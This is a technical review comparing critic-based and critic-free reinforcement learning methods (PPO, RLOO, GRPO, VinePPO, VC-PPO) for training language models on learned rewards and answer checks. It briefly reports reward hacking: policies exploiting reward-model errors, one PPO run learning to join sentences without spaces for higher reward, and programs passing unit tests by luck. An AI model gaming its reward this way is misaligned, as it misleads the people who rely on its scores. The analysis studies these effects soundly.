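Under a learned reward model, PPO at λ = 1 and RLOO with the same KL penalty should exploit the same reward model errors. If one reaches a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence, the difference must come from noise, tuning or implementation, not from the target. Where scores for the same prompt typically differ by less than 1, GRPO should move further from the starting model than PPO and RLOO do at the same β, and learn more from nearly tied responses. It should therefore overoptimize earlier if those small differences are mostly error. Where the spread is well above 1, the KL penalty should keep GRPO closer to the starting model than the other two. A simple test is to multiply the reward by a constant, which should change the results of PPO and RLOO at a fixed β but leave GRPO's almost unchanged.

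When rewards come from an answer check, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation should matter less, because it can magnify 0/1 rewards only by a limited amount and groups with identical rewards provide no learning signal. Many such runs also have no KL penalty. The comparison between PPO and critic-free methods should then depend mainly on the critic, and more so as responses get longer. With λ at 0.95, a good critic could identify the steps that mattered, but a poor one could ruin a long reasoning run. Setting λ to 1 removes the bias from the critic's errors, and the critic is then used only to reduce noise. If the unit tests have a systematic gap, the policy should learn to exploit it under any of these methods once it finds it.

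The mathematics does not determine how large these effects are. Most of it describes the average update or the point where training would converge, but real runs are noisy and stop before then. It also doesn't show whether a reward model's mistakes occur mostly among responses with close scores, where GRPO would magnify them, or in a few greatly overrated responses, where GRPO would limit the damage.

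## Comparisons trained on learned reward models

At λ = 1, PPO and RLOO optimize the same proxy reward on average, so a wide gap between their results must come from something other than the reward. *Back to Basics*, which argued for critic-free preference training, found a very wide gap, but later experiments on one of its two tasks found a much smaller one.

### The *Back to Basics* experiments

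Ahmadian and colleagues used two datasets. TL;DR includes 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) include 112,000 comparisons between chatbot replies. They trained Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, on both datasets and Llama-7B on HH. In each case they fine-tuned the model on example responses, built a reward model from the fine-tuned model, and used that same reward model with every algorithm.

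GPT-4 then compared each policy's responses to 1,000 test prompts with a reference text. For TL;DR, the reference was a human-written summary, and for HH, it was the reply annotators had preferred. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won and, for the Llama runs, the average length of its replies.

| Method | Responses per prompt | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Tokens per reply (HH, Llama) |
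|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| Vanilla policy gradient (critic as baseline, λ = 1, no clipping) | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE, average of past rewards as baseline | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |

RLOO with four responses per prompt had win rates 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points higher than PPO's. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the choice of prompts can't explain gaps that large.

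In the middle rows, vanilla policy gradient still trains a critic but uses it only as a baseline. On Llama, that change recovers 20 of the 32 points. Replacing the critic with a running average of past rewards adds 3 more, and drawing four responses per prompt adds the last 9. Most of PPO's deficit on Llama therefore came from how it used its critic, not from having one. On TL;DR, moving from PPO to vanilla policy gradient adds 2.8 points, while moving from one response to four adds 7.2. Some of that 7.2-point gain may come from the extra data, since RLOO with four responses learns from four times as many per prompt.

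### The λ ablation

Ahmadian and colleagues also varied λ, training Llama on HH with values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell with each lower value. Turning off clipping did no harm and may have helped slightly. Clipping had affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average, so the policy was changing slowly enough not to need it.

Their explanation is that a language model starts preference training in a much better position than a robot controller that begins with random movements, because earlier training has already concentrated its probability on a few sensible continuations. In their fine-tuned Llama model, the most probable token had about 60 per cent of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 had more than 90 per cent, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They argue that updates from such a policy are unlikely to be very noisy, so the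 little noise a critic could remove does not justify the bias it adds.

The results support only part of this argument. Even when token probabilities are concentrated, whole responses can vary a lot. If the most likely token had a 60 per cent chance at every step, a 60-token reply would consist entirely of most likely tokens about 5 times in 100 trillion. The rewards of sampled replies can therefore differ considerably, and RLOO's gains over single-sample REINFORCE suggest that it is still worth reducing noise, which RLOO does without the bias of an inaccurate critic.

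The ablation also can't show that critics in general are poorly suited to preference training. Lowering λ biases the update only when the critic is inaccurate, so the falling reward is evidence that this critic was inaccurate. With a more accurate critic, the reward curve might have been different.

### Treating a response as one action

PPO treats each token as a separate action, but Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the whole response should count as a single action. Like Li and colleagues, they point out that the only reward comes at the end of the response and that adding a token changes the text in a fully predictable way. They argue that the problem therefore reduces to choosing one response for each prompt. In their view, predicting the value of unfinished text is extra work that provides no new information.

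Training adjusts the same token probabilities whether the whole response is treated as one action or each token is treated as a separate action. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the gradient of its log-probability is the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. The two versions differ in the advantage each token receives. Suppose a three-token response scores 1.0 and its tokens incur KL costs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With one action, all three tokens share the total of 0.6. With separate actions at λ = 1, each token's return includes only its own KL cost and the costs and score that come after it, so the returns are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 before subtracting the critic's predictions. Leaving out earlier tokens' costs removes a little noise and adds no bias.

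The two versions performed similarly in the experiments. REINFORCE, which treats the whole response as one action, beat vanilla policy gradient, which treats each token as a separate action, by 0.3 points on TL;DR, 1.5 on HH with Pythia and 3.0 on HH with Llama. These results support the claim that modeling partial responses is unnecessary for short replies. The HH replies in the table averaged at most 61 tokens, so the finding may not apply to reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

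### Signs of a badly behaved PPO run

On HH with Llama, PPO's replies averaged 16.5 tokens, or about a dozen words, which is too short to answer most requests for advice. GPT-4 was told to judge HH replies only on helpfulness but to consider concision as well on TL;DR, so very short replies would have lowered PPO's win rate more on HH. On Llama, the five methods in the table rank in the same order by length as by win rate. GPT-4 may have favoured longer replies regardless of their content, or the better policies may have written fuller answers.

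Another sign is that PPO lost to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on the preference pairs and needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. On HH with Llama, DPO won 61.9 per cent of its comparisons and PPO won 32.0 per cent of its own. Ahmadian and colleagues also tried only a few settings, with two learning rates for PPO and vanilla policy gradient and three for RLOO.

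An inaccurate critic could produce short replies when λ is below 1. Ending a reply collects the reward model's score at once, whereas the estimated return from continuing depends on the critic's value for the unfinished text. If that value is too low, stopping looks better than it is. *Back to Basics* does not test this explanation, but the explanation would fit the λ ablation, since at λ = 1 the observed reward reaches every token in full.

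The choice of checkpoints also makes the win rates harder to interpret. For each method, Ahmadian and colleagues reported the checkpoint that the training reward model scored highest on test prompts. If a policy overoptimizes, this rule tends to pick a checkpoint from after its quality has peaked, which would lower the win rate most for whichever method overoptimized most. Ahmadian and colleagues say that they did not study overoptimization or check GPT-4's judgments against human ones.

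### A stronger PPO on the same summaries

A month later, a separate group published much better PPO results on TL;DR in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024). They rebuilt the summarization pipeline OpenAI described in 2020 and documented more than 20 details that affect the outcome. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds each. GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries of the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time.

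They got this result with λ at 0.95 and without searching over learning rates. Each PPO run trained on a million responses, compared with at most about 300,000 for PPO in *Back to Basics*, and took four passes over each batch. They also started the critic from the reward model. Such a critic initially undervalues unfinished text, because the reward model learned to score only complete summaries and gives negative values almost everywhere else. In one example, the reward model's output stayed between about −7 and −2 for most of the summary and reached 0.65 at the final token. The trained policies still wrote longer summaries than the models they started from, so a critic that starts with this fault can evidently recover.

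Some PPO code divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. When Huang and colleagues turned this step on in an ablation, the summaries became shorter and their win rate fell. Among summaries of similar length, the runs with and without the step did about equally well.

Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) then supplied a close counterpart for RLOO. Hugging Face took the starting models and reward models from Huang and colleagues and trained with RLOO instead of PPO. These are the published TL;DR win rates for Pythia-6.9B:

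| Training run | Method | Win rate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | PPO | 67.6 | GPT-4 |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | RLOO, 2 responses | 74.2 | GPT-4 |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | RLOO, 4 responses | 77.9 | GPT-4 |
| Huang and colleagues | PPO | 77.6 | GPT-3.5 |
| Hugging Face | RLOO, 2 responses | 78.7 | GPT-4 |

The two PPO results differ by 10.0 points, almost as much as the 10.3 points between RLOO and PPO in *Back to Basics*. Different judges may account for part of the gap between the PPO results, but RLOO with two responses also varied by 4.5 points between two teams that both used GPT-4 as the judge. A difference of one or two points between PPO and RLOO in this table is therefore not evidence that either algorithm is better, and Hugging Face describes RLOO only as competitive with PPO.

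Hugging Face's RLOO also had a numerical problem. The software computes each token's probability once while generating a response and again during training, and in a common 16-bit number format the two values differ slightly. PPO clips each token separately, so these small errors rarely matter. Hugging Face's RLOO applied clipping to the whole response, where the errors multiply. In one example, the ratio between the response's two probabilities was 12 before any update, when it should have been exactly 1, and the program discarded the response. PPO lost about 3 per cent of its data this way, compared with 20 to 40 per cent for RLOO. If the 78.7 per cent run had the same problem, RLOO reached that score while discarding at least a fifth of its data.

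*REBEL* (2024) compares the 77.6 and 77.9 per cent figures and concludes that a properly optimized PPO beats single-sample REINFORCE, which had reached 70.7. These numbers come from separate papers, but *REBEL* also includes its own controlled runs at smaller sizes. The paper tests a critic-free method, also called REBEL. For two responses to the same prompt, the method fits the change in their relative log-probability to the difference in their rewards. The paper derives an approximate form of the update in which each response's reward is the other's baseline, much as in RLOO with two responses, but the gradient is also rescaled.

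With the same reward models, REBEL won 55.1 per cent of comparisons at 1.4 billion parameters and 70.2 per cent at 2.8 billion, compared with 51.7 and 67.4 per cent for PPO. REBEL's leads of about 3 points are roughly twice the standard deviation across three seeds, but its policies had also moved slightly further from the starting model. PPO beat DPO by 9 and 14 points in these runs, whereas in *Back to Basics* it led DPO by one point on TL;DR and lost to it on HH.

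### ReMax and larger chat models

Li and colleagues report that ReMax matched or surpassed PPO in their preference-training experiments. They suggest this may be because ReMax is easier to tune, as it has no critic learning rate, λ, clipping threshold or number of passes per batch to set. If so, PPO might do as well after a thorough hyperparameter search, but few teams can run one at this scale. In their timing tests on Llama-2-7B, ReMax ran about 1.6 times as fast as PPO.

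The strongest model in the ReMax paper, trained from Mistral-7B with ReMax, won 94.78 per cent of its comparisons against an older OpenAI model on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, a record for open models of its size. This shows that critic-free training could produce a strong chat model in 2023, but a leaderboard score also depends on the starting model and the reward model, so the score alone is not enough to rank ReMax against PPO.

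A comparison at ten times that size also favours critic-free training. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with PPO, REINFORCE and DPO. PPO and REINFORCE used the same learned reward model and prompts. PPO's critic started from the reward model, as in the work of Huang and colleagues, so the run did not suffer from an untrained critic. A follow-up, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), chose RLOO because of this study, in which it says RLOO performed substantially better than PPO and DPO with similar data. This is the best evidence that the advantage of critic-free methods extends beyond small models and short summaries. As with *Back to Basics*, it is uncertain how much the PPO settings contributed to the result.

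*HelpSteer3-Preference* also suggests how much the reward model matters when the algorithm stays the same. It reports training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with RLOO against three reward models. On Arena Hard, where a language model judges responses to difficult user requests, the starting model scored 62.4 and the trained policies scored 69.8, 80.7 and 87.0. The training prompts changed along with the reward models, so the reward models may not account for all of the difference. Still, the 17-point range among the three RLOO policies is wider than the gap between PPO and RLOO on TL;DR in any of the studies above.

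### GRPO's start with learned rewards

DeepSeek first used GRPO with a learned reward model, although the method is now closely associated with answer checks. The company trained a reward model to score mathematical solutions for DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model from early 2024. GRPO sampled 64 solutions to each question and normalized their scores within the group. Accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, rose from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. DeepSeek compared GRPO with methods that fine-tune a model on its own correct solutions but did not run PPO, so these results don't show whether GRPO was better than PPO under a learned reward.

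DeepSeek kept GRPO for its reasoning model R1 in 2025 but replaced the learned reward with rule-based checks on mathematics, code and similar tasks. It explained that a neural reward model may be subject to reward hacking during large-scale training, and that retraining the reward model takes extra computation and complicates the process. These reasons concern the reward model and would have applied to PPO as well. DeepSeek continued to use learned reward models for general helpfulness and harmlessness, where no program can check the answer.

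### Proxy reward and judged quality

These studies agree that critic-free training uses fewer computing resources. Hugging Face found that RLOO used 50 to 70 per cent less GPU memory than PPO and trained two to three times as fast. The studies also agree that a critic-free method that compares at least two responses per prompt can match PPO under a learned reward model. They disagree about how much it outperforms PPO, with estimates from almost nothing on TL;DR to 32 points on HH.

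Most of the evidence for better quality comes from judgments by other language models, which may share some of the reward model's biases, such as a bias toward longer text. Huang and colleagues found that PPO's win rate rose with the length of its summaries, and they could not tell whether GPT-3.5, the judge, is biased toward longer summaries or whether people would prefer them too. PPO still beat the starting model among summaries of similar length, so length did not explain all of its improvement.

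A higher proxy reward usually came with a higher win rate, as it mostly did in *Back to Basics*, but *REBEL* has clear exceptions. At 2.8 billion parameters, DPO's policy had a proxy reward of 2.40 and PPO's had 2.37, yet DPO's win rate was 53.7 per cent and PPO's was 67.4 per cent. DPO's policy had moved more than twice as far from the starting model, with a KL divergence of 64 against PPO's 27. But a version of DPO that trains on fresh samples had the same proxy reward as PPO and almost the same KL divergence, and its win rate was still 4 percentage points lower.

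Two of the 1-billion-parameter PPO runs by Huang and colleagues failed much more severely. They earned higher rewards than the other runs, even after the KL penalty, but their summaries won less than 20 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5. The policies had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces. The reward model for this size was the weakest of the three. It matched held-out human preferences 63 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5's judgements only about 40 per cent of the time. Hugging Face's RLOO policy of the same size won 40.1 per cent of its comparisons, up from 21.3 per cent for the starting model. But Huang and colleagues had needed several seeds to see the failure, so one good RLOO policy does not show that RLOO cannot fail in the same way.

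## Comparisons trained on checked answers and unit tests

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* by Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) reports PPO scoring 10 points above GRPO in one experiment and 30 points below it in another, with a program checking the answers in both. The ByteDance team started from the same 32-billion-parameter model each time and mainly changed how PPO trained and used its critic. Other studies' results fall between these two and disagree on which method is better.

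Almost all of these studies use mathematics problems with known answers. Solutions can be far longer than the chat replies in *Back to Basics*, so a critic that could distinguish good steps from bad ones would be more useful.

### What a critic learns about individual steps

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) compared PPO, RLOO and GRPO on two open models, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B. They trained on questions from MATH and from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems. For each model and dataset, every method started from the same fine-tuned model and trained on 64 responses per question. A response earned 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The team tuned PPO thoroughly on the smaller model, varying the KL coefficient, batch size, sampling temperature, λ and other settings, and reused the best values on the larger one. They searched λ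 between 0.95 and 1 and chose 1.

The team reused PPO's settings for RLOO and GRPO, except for the KL coefficient, which it tuned again to keep training stable. The searches for PPO and for the critic-free methods both included 0.0001 and 0.003. PPO did best with 0.0001 and the critic-free methods with 0.003, a penalty 30 times as strong. This difference fits the idea that updates are noisier without a critic but doesn't prove it.

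The comparison also included a new method, VinePPO, which keeps PPO's update but replaces the critic with extra sampling. It divides a solution into steps, often a sentence or a line of algebra. At the start of each step, the current policy writes K new continuations (nine by default), and their average reward estimates the value of the solution so far:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\text{continuation } k \text{ from } s), \qquad A = \hat V(s_{\text{after}}) - \hat V(s_{\text{before}})$$

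Every token in a step gets the same advantage, the value after the step minus the value before it. This is PPO's advantage at λ = 0 with sampled estimates in place of the critic's predictions. The sampled estimates are correct on average, whereas a critic's errors would bias the advantage.

One problem in the paper is to find g(4), given f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. The policy set x to 4 instead of solving f(x) = 4. VinePPO gave that step an advantage of −0.6 and every other step 0. GRPO would have penalised all the steps equally, including the correct arithmetic.

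VinePPO reached the highest accuracy with both models on both datasets. Its lead was larger on MATH, the harder set, where PPO's accuracy was 42.8 per cent with the 7-billion-parameter model. PPO and VinePPO differed only in how they estimated values, so the result is good evidence that accurate values for individual steps help when the reward is an answer check, but it doesn't show that a trained critic can supply them.

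VinePPO's extra sampling slows each training step. With the larger model on MATH, a step took 583 seconds, compared with 312 for PPO. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time, because it needed about a third as many steps. With the smaller model, it needed a third of the time. Sampling nine continuations per reasoning step also worked better than sampling three or one, even when measured by time.

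Kazemnejad and colleagues then tested PPO's critic directly. They estimated the true value at many points in the solutions, using 256 continuations from each point. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to 65 per cent, while the share for VinePPO's sampled estimates was between 70 and 90 per cent throughout training. The team also gave the critic five possible next steps and checked whether it scored the best one highest. For most of training, it did little better than the one in five expected from guessing. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The team hypothesised that early steps resemble the training data and later ones vary more, so memorisation helps the critic only at the start.

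However, this critic was well trained by the usual measure, as its predictions explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in the true values. Questions differ greatly in difficulty, while most steps barely change the chance of success, so a critic can explain most of the variance by recognizing hard questions, even if it cannot tell a good step from a bad one. Near-ties among the five candidates make the ranking test difficult, but VinePPO's nine-sample estimates did well on it.

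This would explain why simpler methods can perform about as well as PPO. At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline. If it has mainly learned how hard each question is, it provides about the same information as RLOO's average reward over the other responses to that question.

Some critics seem to learn more. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) took a policy and its critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, froze the critic, calibrated its predictions and continued training the policy with those predictions as the only reward. With a continuous version of this reward, the policy at first surpassed PPO trained on the answer check, but later lost the gain. The critic must therefore have predicted success fairly well, and the paper reports that it did so over the later part of a response, where the VinePPO team's critic was at its worst. However, judging whether a nearly finished solution will succeed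 is an easier test than choosing among five next steps.

### Where the critic starts

The kind of reward affects how PPO's critic can be initialized. A learned reward model already reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score on the right scale, so a team can initialize the critic with a copy of it, as Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues did for summaries. An answer checker is a program with no parameters to copy, so the team has to initialize the critic another way.

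Developers can build the critic from the language model itself, as they do with reward models. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts its critic from the same base model as the policy, with random values in the new output layer. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) also starts the critic from the base model, which in this case handles images as well as text. Such a critic can process mathematics from the start but must still learn to predict which solutions succeed.

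A team can also start the critic from a reward model trained for another purpose. Yuan and colleagues describe this as common practice but found that it failed badly. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on hard problems, including some from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1. With λ at 0.95 and the critic started from a reward model, the policy's responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

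The answer check took no account of length, so Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the advantages. Like the critic for summaries, theirs undervalued unfinished text, so its predictions started low and rose as the response grew. Each rise increased the advantages computed with GAE, even though the response had not become more likely to be correct. The team found that earlier tokens received more inflated advantages and concluded that this bias led the policy to write shorter responses.

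PPO recovered from the same poor start on summaries, probably because they are short. At λ = 0.95, some of the final reward reaches even the early tokens of a short summary and can correct the policy while the critic improves, but almost none reaches the early tokens of a solution several thousand tokens long.

Yuan and colleagues stopped the responses from collapsing by pretraining the critic. They froze the policy, sampled responses from it and trained the critic to predict the actual final rewards. The critic's error fell quickly at first and then more slowly. They interpret the fast phase as the critic finding the right range of values and the slow phase as learning which tokens lead to success.

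The amount of critic pretraining seemed to matter. After 100 steps of policy training, AIME accuracy was 20.6 per cent with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1 per cent with 100 and 25.1 per cent with 150. The team suggests that the critic may have overfitted in the longest run. AIME has few questions, so part of this pattern may be noise. GRPO needs no critic pretraining, so choosing PPO adds a training job and a setting to tune.

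### How far the policy relies on the critic

PPO uses λ twice, once to compute the policy's advantages and once to set the targets that the critic learns to predict. At λ = 0.95, the target for an early token consists mostly of the critic's own later predictions, so the final reward is slow to influence what the critic predicts for early tokens. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the critic, which then learns directly from final rewards, and kept a lower value for the policy. They argue that the critic can still learn from noisy targets because it is fitting an average, while noise in the advantages slows the policy's learning.

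They call PPO with both repairs value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. With a pretrained critic and the critic's λ fixed at 1, they tried four values for the policy's λ:

| Policy's λ | AIME accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1 | 29.4 |

GRPO scored 35.8 per cent with the same limit of about 8,000 tokens. PPO scored lower than GRPO at 1, where the critic was only a baseline, but higher at 0.95 and 0.99, where the policy also used the critic's predictions within the response. This is the best evidence here that a trained critic can help with individual steps, as VinePPO's sampled values did. It depends on single scores from a small test, but the gap between 0.99 and 1 is large, at about 12 points.

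*Open-Reasoner-Zero* found the opposite. Hu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO, a 0/1 answer check and no KL penalty. With λ = 1, the training reward rose quickly and levelled off at about 0.8. With λ = 0.95, it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response lengths became unstable. They also found that λ = 1 worked better on a fine-tuned Llama model.

The accuracy of the critics may explain the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues trained theirs on the policy's own responses beforehand, while the critic in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* began with a random output layer. Batch size may also explain it. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* averaged each update over 8,192 responses, 64 for each of 128 prompts, which already removes much of the noise that a lower λ is meant to reduce. Neither team tested these explanations by swapping critics or batch sizes.

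The amount of data may also have helped the critic in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. The critic took 12 training steps for each policy step. PPO stayed stable at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which produces varied text. In the VinePPO experiments, PPO diverged at that temperature with 512 responses per update, although VinePPO benefited from the variety.

Another weakness of a fixed λ below 1 is that it ties each advantage to the same short stretch of following text, whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000. VAPO, a successor to VC-PPO, therefore sets λ closer to 1 for longer responses, so that each advantage takes in more of what follows. *CVPO* (Jia, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes VAPO as VC-PPO with this change and a loss computed over tokens, and cites it as evidence that well-trained critics can outperform GRPO.

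### Scores for PPO and GRPO

Jia and colleagues also ran VAPO themselves and got a much less favourable result. Two further studies compared ordinary PPO with critic-free methods. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve contest problems using Python. Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

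| Study | Model | Test | With a critic | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, 8,000-token limit | 32B | AIME | PPO 5.6, VC-PPO 41.9 | 35.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 16,000-token limit | 32B | AIME 2024 | VC-PPO 48.8 | 38.9 |
| Jia and colleagues | 7B | AIME 2024 | VAPO 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Jia and colleagues | 7B | MATH-500 | VAPO 45.2 | 66.5 |
| Hu, Liu and colleagues | 7B, with Python | Average of five contests | PPO 21.85 | 22.58 |
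| Huang, Sheng and Zheng | 4B | GSM8K | PPO 81.05 | 85.60 |
| Huang, Sheng and Zheng | 4B | MATH-500 | PPO 69.40 | 70.20 |

The scores from Yuan and colleagues show how misleading the name of an algorithm can be. A comparison of GRPO with their unrepaired PPO would have suggested that critics are useless for long reasoning, and a comparison with VC-PPO suggests the reverse. (Their summary says that the repairs raised accuracy from 5.6 to 49.0 per cent, but the two runs had different length limits. At the same limit, the increase was from 5.6 to 41.9.)

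VC-PPO's lead at the longer limit is narrow in scope. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so a 10-point lead amounts to three questions. Given 32 attempts at each question, VC-PPO solved 73.3 per cent and GRPO 70.0 per cent, a difference of one question. VC-PPO's advantage at this limit was therefore mostly greater reliability on problems that GRPO's policy could also solve sometimes. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GRPO scored slightly higher, at 49.4 per cent against 48.8. Most of the training data was mathematics, so VC-PPO's benefit may not extend far beyond that subject.

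*Open-Reasoner-Zero* provides a looser comparison. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1 per cent on AIME 2024, while a model that DeepSeek had trained with GRPO from the same base scored 47.0. The margins on MATH-500 and GPQA were 0.6 and 0.5 points. Hu, Zhang and colleagues stress that their run took a tenth as many training steps, but a step can contain any number of responses. They also used different training questions and added a final stage on problems that the model had rarely solved. The result shows that PPO at λ = 1 can match a strong GRPO model, but not that the critic contributed anything a group average would not have.

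#### VAPO at 7 billion parameters

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with an answer check as the reward. VAPO scored slightly higher than GRPO on AIME 2024 and lower on the other four tests, by as much as 21 points on MATH-500. They used an asynchronous version of GRPO because ordinary GRPO made responses drastically shorter in their setup. Responses can therefore shrink even without PPO or a bad critic.

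VAPO's critic was probably weak in these runs. Jia and colleagues report a λ of 0.1 for the critic's targets, whereas Yuan and colleagues recommend 1. Jia and colleagues also accepted a pretrained critic once its loss was below 1 and its explained variance was above 0. These thresholds are lenient, because with rewards of 1 and −1, a critic that always predicts 0 has a squared error of 1. So this comparison is better evidence that VAPO depends on its critic than that GRPO is the stronger method.

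Their own method, CVPO, also uses a critic and beat GRPO on all five tests, scoring 23.7 per cent on AIME 2024 and 80.2 per cent on MATH-500. It weights the advantages in two ways. The first emphasizes questions of suitable difficulty, which GRPO could also do. The second depends on how much the critic's predictions vary within a response, so GRPO, which has no critic, cannot use it. With only the second weighting, CVPO scored 18.8 per cent on AIME 2024 and 76.5 per cent on MATH-500, and beat GRPO on every test except AIME 2025, where the two were almost equal. Even a mediocre critic may therefore provide useful information about a response, although nobody has repeated this result.

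#### Results that favour critic-free methods

Hu, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model to write and run Python while solving contest problems. Their critic-free method subtracts the group's average reward, as GRPO does, but then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. They describe it as PPO at λ = 1 with this two-step normalization replacing the critic. The method averaged 24.10 per cent over five contests, compared with 22.58 for GRPO and 21.85 for PPO.

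The ranking among the three is less clear on individual tests:

| Contest | REINFORCE++ with group baseline | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.83 | 31.66 | 30.20 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.18 | 21.87 | 21.66 |
| HMMT 2024 | 18.95 | 17.70 | 18.43 |
| HMMT 2025 | 17.91 | 16.97 | 15.00 |
| CMIMC | 25.62 | 24.68 | 23.95 |

About 70 per cent of the new method's lead over GRPO comes from AIME 2025. PPO and GRPO are best treated as tied here, since GRPO's average lead is only 0.73 points and PPO was ahead on HMMT 2024. Each score averages 32 attempts per question, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the effect of having few questions or training only once. The paper also does not report PPO's λ or how its critic was initialized, both of which had large effects in experiments by Yuan and colleagues.

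The choice between critic-free methods can matter more than that. On logic puzzles in which some characters always lie, the version of REINFORCE++ without a group baseline averaged 62.1, against GRPO's 55.7. When Hu, Liu and colleagues trained models on only 30 AIME questions, GRPO reached 95 per cent on those questions but scored 0 on the following year's contest, while REINFORCE++ reached 71 per cent and scored 2.5. With 16 attempts per question, REINFORCE++ scored 40.0 on the new contest and GRPO scored 0.4. They attribute GRPO's weaker results to its division by the standard deviation within each group. If they are right, GRPO's scores reflect this division as much as the absence of a critic.

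Huang, Sheng and Zheng tested all four of the main methods on Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same training questions and at most 285 steps:

| Method | AMC 2023 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Gradient noise relative to signal (×10⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 52.50 | 81.05 | 69.40 | 24.11 | 1.74 |
| ReMax | 45.00 | 82.41 | 70.80 | 24.55 | 1.63 |
| RLOO | 47.50 | 83.93 | 70.60 | 23.81 | 1.67 |
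| GRPO | 52.50 | 85.60 | 70.20 | 23.07 | 1.43 |

No method leads on every benchmark. PPO and GRPO tie for first on AMC 2023, where one question changes the score by 2.5 points, and ReMax is first on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. The differences on MATH-500 are smaller than its sampling error of about 2 points. The difference between PPO and GRPO is convincing only on GSM8K, which has more than 1,300 questions. GRPO leads there by 4.55 points.

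The last column is more surprising because PPO had the noisiest gradients relative to their signal, even though the usual reason for using a critic is to reduce noise. The critic may not have had time to become useful in 285 steps. ReMax and RLOO were only slightly less noisy than PPO, so the baseline made little difference except in GRPO, which also weights the prompts differently. A longer run with a pretrained critic could produce a different ranking.

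### Code and unit tests

Yuan and colleagues also tested their models on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. At the longer limit, VC-PPO scored 12.8 per cent and GRPO 12.6. At the shorter one, VC-PPO scored 11.4 per cent and the unrepaired PPO 7.3. The models had trained mostly on mathematics, so these scores measure how well that training carries over to programming. In the tool-use experiment by Hu, Liu and colleagues, the policy wrote code during training to solve mathematics problems. Neither experiment shows how the methods rank for training on unit tests.

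If the reward is 1 when a program passes every test and 0 otherwise, the updates work as they do with an answer check. A reward equal to the share of tests passed changes the comparison. Suppose a policy writes eight programs for a task with 20 tests. Seven pass 10 tests and get a reward of 0.50, and one passes 11 and gets 0.55. RLOO gives the best program an advantage of 0.05, as does PPO at λ = 1 if its critic predicts 0.50. GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, the same as it would give a program that passed all 20 tests while the others passed none.

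This helps on tasks that no program yet solves completely, but GRPO reinforces a program just as strongly if it passed the extra test by luck, for example because it always returns 0 and one test expects 0.

Unit tests also affect how long it takes to estimate values. Most tests need a complete program, so an unfinished one can't be scored directly. VinePPO would have to finish the program nine times at every step and run the tests on each version. That is practical when the tests take milliseconds, but slow when each run has to build and start large software. A trained critic estimates the value from the unfinished code without running tests, so slow tests strengthen the case for using one, provided it can learn which code is likely to pass.

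## Experiments that change the reward and keep the algorithms

Ahmadian and colleagues used a different reward from the teams that trained on mathematics, but their models, prompts, response lengths and tuning also differed, so comparing their rankings alone can't isolate the effect of the reward. A better test is to run the same algorithms from the same starting model and change only the reward.

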